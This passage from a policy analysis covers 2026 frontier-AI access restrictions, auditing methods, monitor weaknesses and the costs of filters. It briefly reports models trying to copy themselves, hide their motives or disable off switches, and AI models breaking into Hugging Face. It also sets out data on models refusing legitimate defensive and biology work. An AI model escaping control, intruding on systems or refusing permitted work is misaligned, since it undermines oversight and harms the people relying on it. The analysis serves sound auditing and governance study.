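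The Atlantic Council also wants the government to publish its rules in advance, including which abilities trigger a review, what separates an emergency from a fault the developer can repair, how much notice the government must give and how its decisions can be appealed. CAISI would evaluate the model, and Commerce's export bureau could restrict it only after a written finding from CAISI. This would separate the people who judge the danger from those who issue the order, though both would still work for the Commerce Secretary. CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director.

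Developers may also stop telling the government about faults if this can get their models banned. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave a similar warning in June, according to Nolan. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. An expiry date also helps a little, because it limits what a company risks by reporting a fault.

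The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could still avoid these limits by citing foreign access as its concern and using export controls again, unless Congress closed that route too.

### Copies that nobody can stop

None of these orders would cover a copy that the developer doesn't control. SB 1047's shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or something similar. This limit is partly a matter of fairness, since a company can't promise to switch off a stranger's computer. It also exists because few of the steps on the shutdown list work on a downloaded model. Nobody has a complete record of the copies or a channel for sending them a shutdown command. A government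 can punish people in its own country who keep running the model, but it has to find them first, and people abroad may be beyond its power.

A permission that lapses doesn't help either if the weights are readable. Whoever holds them can remove any code that asks for a renewal.

The remaining option is control over computing. A hosting company can cut off a thief who rents its machines if it works out what the thief is running. Only a restriction built into the chips would stop a thief who owns the machines, and chips already in use don't have one. The options would be much the same if a model copied itself to outside computers. Semafor reported that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable an off switch.

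Shutting down the official service can make things worse after a theft. If someone stole the weights of Fable 5 and an order like the one of 12 June followed, software maintainers would lose the model they use to find and repair flaws, while the thief could keep using the stolen copy against them.

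## What restrictions do to outside auditing

Measures that protect a model from theft also shut out people who want to check its developer's claims. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for a general release. In June 2026, The Straits Times' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and why was it blocked?* reported that outside researchers had no access to verify Anthropic's claims about the model. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said it was hard to judge the model's significance without more hands-on testing.

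About 200 organisations were in the programme by then, but their job was to find flaws in software, not to audit Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats access for defenders, independent evaluators and governments as separate matters. An outside body, the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested Mythos Preview, but Wang and other academics could neither repeat its tests nor try their own.

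Anthropic also had reason to be wary of outsiders. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the unauthorised group that used Mythos Preview in April got in through access meant for a contractor. Every auditor with deep access is another possible route for a thief, but when a developer refuses that access, some of its claims go unchecked by anyone else.

### Three levels of access

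*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that sending a model queries and reading its answers is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended query access as the necessary minimum. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper did not settle when auditors need deeper access.

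Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sorted access into three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Queries, the model's written reasoning, and versions without refusal training or filters | That a dangerous ability or a jailbreak exists | Abilities the prompts don't bring out, and many backdoors |
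| 2: grey-box | Fine-tuning, and the probability of each token | How likely a rare answer is, and what the model can do after more training | Much of what happens inside the model |
| 3: white-box | Full view of the model's internal activity, and custom training methods | Signs of deception or hidden abilities that don't appear in the answers | Hidden aims that nobody yet knows how to detect |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who sends the prompt 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. With level 2 access, the auditor can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to find the 0.01% chance directly. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can remove its refusals, which shows what a thief could do with stolen weights.

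An auditor can get Level 3 access by working on site or through a special API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even so, as of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Auditors also need documents and time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report using non-public material from the company. Anthropic argued in the report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

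### What good behaviour cannot prove

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks a hidden aim. If a model with a hidden aim gives the same answers during tests as a model without one, no test of their answers can tell them apart.

One paper compares the access that laws and guidelines assume auditors have with the access they normally get. It defines an "audit gap" as a case where auditors have less access than they need to check a claim. All seven main cases it examined, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, had at least one such gap. The ratings involve judgement, and the paper checked only four of the 21 instruments on its full list against the primary legal text.

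Looking inside a model can help auditors. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that queries miss. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

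Those error rates are less impressive if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would raise about 100 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the test examples. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internals are too immature to close the gap on their own.

The best level of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. They set three tasks:

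- **Measuring bias:** estimating how differently a model treats two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- **Detecting manipulation:** noticing when a developer passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Deeper access was decisive.
- **Detecting lies:** spotting false replies from four large language models. Seeing a single layer of internal activity brought most of the benefit. For kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training, more access did not always help.

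A developer that won't show its model's internals could therefore offer a bias auditor more queries instead, but this would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspects manipulation. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the number of queries needed to make up for the lack of internal access may be quite different for a frontier model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues were more sceptical about replacing access with queries, because some backdoors are very hard to find with queries even if the auditor has all the training data.

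### What deeper access puts at risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped the security risks for RUSI after consulting 39 experts. "High" means that a kind of access is a main way of carrying out an attack, "medium" that it helps meaningfully, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. A selection from their matrix:

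| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leaks | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
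| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues rank the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Even queries carry some risk, because a rival could train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Google, which develops frontier models itself, supported the project. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. For example, queries are rated "high" for bypassing safeguards and reading the internals is rated "high" for theft, but theft would be much worse because the developer can't recall stolen weights.

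In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. An auditor who only reads a model's internal activity on Meta's own servers would pose a much smaller risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only what a particular test needs and making their credentials expire automatically.

### Shared keys as an audit record

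Dividing control of a model among several keyholders could make the model easier to audit. If an enclave needs approval from the keyholders' servers before each run, the servers can sign and store a record of every approval. Each record could give the time, the keyholders who agreed, the fingerprints of the model and its software, the stated purpose and the number of requests allowed. It could also contain the previous record's fingerprint, so that deleting a record would break the chain of fingerprints. An auditor could then compare the approvals with the enclave's count of runs.

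A charter could also require an auditor's approval for certain steps, such as the first internal use of a new model. Under a six-of-nine rule, the enclave's software would have to require the auditor's signature as well as six approvals. Giving the auditor one ordinary share of the key would not be enough, because any six other parties could go ahead without the auditor. Since the signature requirement gives the auditor a veto, the charter should also set a deadline for using it.

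The record would show what the keyholders permitted but not what the model did, and a single entry might cover a quota of a million requests. Anyone running a readable copy of the model outside the system would leave no entries.

Shared keys can also prevent an audit, because auditors have to run the model too. In Forethought's proposed project, any four of the nine founders could block an audit by refusing to decrypt the model. Even if the founders decided independently and approved 91% of requests, as in the earlier example, they would have about a 30% chance of blocking at least one of four quarterly audits. Real refusals would be more damaging than random ones, since founders with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

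### Bringing the auditor to the model

Other industries let inspectors see secrets without taking them away. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's computers and may not remove copies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for AI, with company laptops, logs of what evaluators do, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor.

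METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One evaluator spent three weeks on site and found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's monitoring system misclassify the activity of the company's internal AI agents, which made the monitors much less likely to check that activity. Querying the model could not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had a harder time investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI that summer. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they also had so much material that they left much of the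 analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident.

Both companies then promised evaluators employee-level access. In October, Anthropic gave it to six METR staff, who can publish their findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in certain categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the redactions, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish.

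OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

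One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the pledge. The right to report a refusal is still valuable because it lets readers see where the developer limited the audit.

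Evaluators on site may also become too close to the company. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators objected to other significant business ties of this kind.

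### Testing without copying

An enclave can let an auditor test a model without getting its weights or showing the developer the test questions. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the first test with both protections on a proprietary frontier-class model. If the test runs on the developer's own machines, a physical attack on the enclave would expose the questions, but the developer already has the weights.

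Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would use enclaves to examine a model's internals. To support a claim that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, for example, the developer would supply three kinds of evidence:

1. A probe that recognises from the model's internal activity when a request is of this kind.
2. An experiment showing which parts of the model cause the refusal, because switching them off makes refusals less common.
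3. A comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

The auditor would repeat all three methods inside the enclave, using a fixed amount of computing and pass marks that the developer can't lower, and would publish the result even if the evidence failed. Agreement between the three is more convincing than one good probe score, though a developer might still train a model to pass them all.

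Seth and Sankarapu thought this was feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the overhead would be prohibitive above 405 billion. The small slowdown measured for a 229-billion-weight model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips suggests that they were too pessimistic about overhead, at least for ordinary inference. *Double Blind Evals* also plays down the overhead. It says the next step is to link many protected machines, which models with trillions of weights will need.

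*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Some of the reasons are practical. For example, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

### Standing rights and legal protection

If auditors need new consent for each visit, the developer or a blocking group of keyholders can choose when audits happen. A standing right of access removes that choice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and international nuclear inspectors can arrive unannounced. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment because AI companies change their internal systems so often that a periodic review soon goes out of date.

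Keyholders could build such a right into the enclave's software. They would agree once that a named auditor may run a fixed number of tests each month, and the software would accept the auditor's signature in place of six approvals. Removing the right should take more votes than an ordinary decision, or the same blocking group could abolish it.

Permanent access gives anyone who steals the auditor's credentials more time to exploit them. The parties can reduce this risk by making the auditor's right of access permanent but the credentials temporary. The software would issue the auditor a new credential for each month's tests, valid only inside the enclave, without asking the keyholders.

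Independent testers who try to defeat a model's safeguards to report the weakness look much like attackers, and may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Hurel and colleagues therefore include "safe harbour" terms among their recommended controls. Under these terms, the developer promises not to hold testers liable for good-faith research, and testers agree to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. This protects people who already have access, but does not require the developer to give anyone access.

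Employees who talk to auditors may also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

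### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks more of developers than current American federal rules do. Developers who sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues set out what the code says about access:

- Evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most tests. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.
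- For monitoring after release, they should get the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.
- Where appropriate to the risk and the test, they should also get information such as system prompts, training data and earlier results.

The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues read it as requiring at least level 1, and think developers could already provide level 2 safely. A developer could sign the code and still keep outsiders away from the model's internals.

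No US federal law requires independent audits of frontier models. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 only encourages companies to work with an outside auditor. The government gets early access to models under a framework it has not published, but this does not give independent researchers any right to test them.

Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law omits the outside safety checks that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. According to Goyal and colleagues, it also defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger its duty to report incidents. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules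 on safety frameworks, but not whether their models are safe.

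## What restrictions cost legitimate users

Access restrictions hinder many people besides auditors. In 2026, security teams, biologists, companies with confidential data and customers outside the United States all had trouble using restricted models for ordinary work.

### Refused work

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's security team, which did not yet know whose models they were, wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched.

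According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first sent the incident log to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

The attacker faced fewer restrictions than the defender because OpenAI had been testing its models with weakened refusals and without the filters it uses for customers (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the security team tried first as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that Fable 5's filters are not meant to stop, so blocking the team was a mistake by its own standards.

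Developers reply that defenders can apply for vetted access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. This helps only those who apply before they need it, because even Anthropic's quickest approval may take two days, and an intruder can do a lot of damage in that time. Even approval may not be enough. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates, and Daybreak Blue barely changes this for advanced work.

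*Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, attributes the refusal to limits on what the provider could check. OpenMined, which develops technology for controlling how data is used, suggests that Hugging Face could have sent proof that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was analysing them. The provider could then have made a narrow exception. That could be quicker than vetting, though an intruder who had taken over a company's systems might be able to produce the same proof.

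Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a security team can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business is built on open models, but the blocked requests are documented.

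### How often models refuse harmless requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused legitimate requests for help with cyber defence. The 2,390 requests came from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly general answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

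The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none of the requests about log analysis, probably because those requests contained little attack vocabulary, whereas Hugging Face's logs contained a lot.

Students got more refusals when they said they were authorised. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's role as a defender, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too. If so, defenders need a way to prove their authorisation outside the conversation, which vetting provides.

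A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent working alone may fail at its task. At the rates above, an agent that had to analyse some malware and then secure the affected system would be refused at least once 63% of the time (1 − 0.657 × 0.562), if the two refusals were independent.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On one set of prompts, FalseReject, the refusal rate ranged from 15.2% to 45.2% depending on the model. On another, OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5's separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of the failures on that set, so retraining the model to refuse less would have left most of them in place.

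Test designers choose such prompts because they are difficult, so ordinary users should meet far fewer refusals. Current models rarely refuse prompts from older sets of harmless ones. Anthropic also considers signs that an account is trustworthy when it filters requests to Opus 5 and 5.5, which may reduce mistakes for established customers more than for new ones.

### The breadth of Fable 5's filters

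At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. The figure would be about the same if one user in 20 hit a filter in every session and everyone else never did.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. The filter also caught everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the safeguards cut the model's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

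Switching to an older model probably also weakened answers in longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap.

After the model returned in July with a new cybersecurity filter, *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* collected complaints from programmers on Reddit and similar sites that the filter was blocking many software tasks. This evidence is anecdotal, and satisfied users have less reason to post. But Anthropic had predicted such blocking when it introduced the filter, so the programmers were probably right that more tasks were being blocked, though they may have misjudged how many.

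AI researchers objected more to the hidden limits on their work. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it apologised and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

Anthropic defends the broad filters by saying that a narrower biology filter would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, delaying the model for everyone. That is a reasonable trade for most users, though it disadvantaged biologists. In August, the company retrained the filter with more detailed rules on what to allow, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interruptions.

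Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the August update, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Much of that research looks dangerous to outsiders. For example, to develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic again offers these researchers vetted access, through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

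### Lost privacy

Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the logs within its systems. Customers of a hosted model have to send their data to the provider. Some had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider would not store their prompts or the model's answers.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 overrode those agreements for all traffic to the new model. Customers could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. They could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. Individual subscribers lost nothing because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

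The rule was a serious obstacle for some businesses. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain people may read. A company may also have to notify its customers and change its contracts before another supplier can store their data.

Anthropic replies that it can't investigate misuse without records, because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Records can also protect a company when a thief is using its stolen credentials, which the developer may notice only because the traffic differs from the company's usual pattern. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read stored conversations by default, but a few approved reviewers can open them in specified cases, such as after an automated warning.

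This is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to hold them. Anthropic concedes this by planning an alternative that leaves the records in the customer's own systems. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the encryption keys, and the monitoring software sends its warnings to their own staff. This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but less well if the customer's management is behind the misuse, because the customer would then be reviewing warnings about itself.

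Large companies had the most influence on this arrangement. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important. The interim offer of zero retention is for internal business applications. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can request zero retention through a form. A small law firm owes its clients the same confidentiality as a large one but has less bargaining power. The firm must accept 30-day retention or use a less capable model if Anthropic finds it ineligible.

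### Delay and paperwork

Academic researchers often get access through programmes that offer free accounts, credits or computing time. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, studied what happens between winning such an award and being allowed to use it, and called this the authorisation gap.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, recorded the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026. A programme qualified if it provided advanced models or computing for AI, was aimed at academic or nonprofit researchers, published its terms, and was taking applications or planned to. Ten qualified, including six run by AI developers. Of the other five, three had passed their deadlines and two were general cloud-credit schemes that didn't mention AI.

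An AI model then answered the same ten questions about each programme, in two separate passes that could not see each other's results. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could meet. Both passes found just three in total, and nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. The terms were much vaguer about what happens after the award:

| Missing or unclear in the public terms | First pass | Second pass |
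|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Who is liable for how people use the access | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last row is the least reliable. The two passes gave the same detailed answer for only half of the programmes, and the totals include cases where the terms were merely unclear, so the totals don't show that eight or nine in ten researchers get stuck.

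Lavinda was awarded a workspace with 25 places and wanted to share it with supervised students for work on public data, but got stuck waiting for the university's IT department. University policy told staff to contact the department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda sent a request and received an automated ticket, but nobody had answered after 18 days, or by the time the paper came out. This is one case, described by the person it happened to, so it shows how a delay can arise but not how often it does.

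The developer was not responsible for that delay. The policy also covered free products, so a downloaded open-weight model might have been delayed too. But an award, unlike a downloaded model, can expire while the university is deciding. If a one-year award has already started, an 18-day wait uses up 5% of it. Lavinda also found that approvals under Anthropic's life-sciences programme last a year, or about six months for high-risk work, so some biologists have to renew twice a year.

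Lavinda argues that universities with established AI contracts and reviewers have a routine way to put an award to use, while the first researcher to win one elsewhere has to find or create a procedure. This is plausible, although the study did not compare institutions. Programmes could test it by publishing what share of their awards researchers use and how long they take to start using them.

### Sudden loss

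Customers who have passed every check can still lose access to a model overnight. When the US order of June 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, foreign politicians treated it as proof that their countries depended too heavily on the United States. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can shut off infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

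The immediate damage was smaller than these reactions suggest. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that Fable 5 had been available for only three days and that Anthropic's other models kept working. A hospital could hardly have come to depend on a new model in three days, so Carns's remark is better evidence of political alarm than of harm to patients.

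The same order could do far more harm if it applied to a model that businesses had used for a year. The technology advisory firm Gartner recommends ranking the processes that rely on a model and choosing a replacement for each in advance. Some processes should stop or go back to human staff if only a weaker model is available. Contracts may not help much. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation, so customers should check whether they would have any remedy.

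Foreign defenders waited longer than American ones. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing's international partners.

Europe had already begun planning for more independence. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission presented a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. One proposal aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The whole package calls for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

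The UK has announced a £500 million fund for domestic AI, but Mishcon de Reya judged that no British model could compete with Fable 5 and that the gap would not close quickly. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford questioned whether Europe should try to match the largest American systems. She preferred smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. Smaller models would give Europe a fallback sooner, but they would be less capable.

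### Moving to other models

Users who are tired of refusals can also switch to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interruptions. His business benefits when customers use several models, and he gave no numbers. OpenMined reports that Airbnb and the investment firm Bridgewater have begun evaluating or adopting Chinese open-weight models.

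It is hard to tell how much of this movement the restrictions caused. According to OpenMined, CAISI found that use of Chinese models rose substantially after DeepSeek R1 came out in early 2025, long before Fable 5's filters. Low prices and the freedom to modify a model are also reasons to switch. The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of a user leaving because of a refusal, since the team tried the hosted models first.

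A restriction backfires when it drives a legitimate user to an open-weight model. The user still gets the work done, but without outside filtering or monitoring, and an attacker could have downloaded the same model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue". He was right about analysing attack logs, but his argument doesn't apply to abilities that open-weight models still lack. In cybersecurity, they have trailed the best closed models by several months.

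Switching is also easier for some users than for others. Hugging Face had its own servers and engineers who knew how to run a large model. A small company under attack would probably have to rent servers, and so send the attacker's data and its own stolen credentials to a hosting company. A virologist who needs the best available model may find no open-weight equivalent. Foreign customers have a particularly strong reason to switch, because vetting cannot protect them from an order based on nationality.

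## Whether restricting access concentrates power

When a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, its own staff can still use the model to do work that rivals, journalists and most governments can't match. The developer can also give early access to friends and refuse it to critics. A model controlled by one organisation is easier to capture than one held by thousands of people, because a government, a faction or a few executives need to win over only that organisation. This matters more as models become more dangerous, because the abilities worth keeping from criminals are also useful to people who want power.

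### Companies as gatekeepers

The best-known recent defence of open release is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia and Meta, and more than 270 by 3 August. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) quotes its argument that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warned that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create a new "digital feudalism".

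Three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI APIs in live products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that dissidents need open-weight models. He describes an activist who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her plans, and her government can ask the company for them. She also may not have a bank card that the company accepts. If she runs a model on her own laptop, nobody else can see what she asks it. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak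 for the personal assistants activists need.

Other critics object to the gatekeeper having this authority at all, however it is used. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with AI research without telling users. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic's real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make.

Both camps have money at stake. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that every downloaded model needs chips, which Nvidia sells, and that Meta earns its money from advertising and can undercut its rivals by giving weights away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models. OpenAI later signed the letter too, though it offers its best models only through an API. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that neither open weights nor a government-backed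 slowdown would change who owns the most powerful systems.

### The government as gatekeeper

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) explains how a government could abuse the power to approve models. If a developer can't sell a model until officials approve it, the officials can demand concessions. The first administration might ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with its policies. Loesel's example is China, which made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until models also met ideological standards. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because China already censored the internet and American courts can strike down restrictions on speech.

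Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* likewise argues that the greater danger is the government favouring one kind of model over another. After the orders and requests of June 2026, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that, without clear rules, companies had to deal with personalities and politics as well as policy. Amazon, for example, took its concerns about Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

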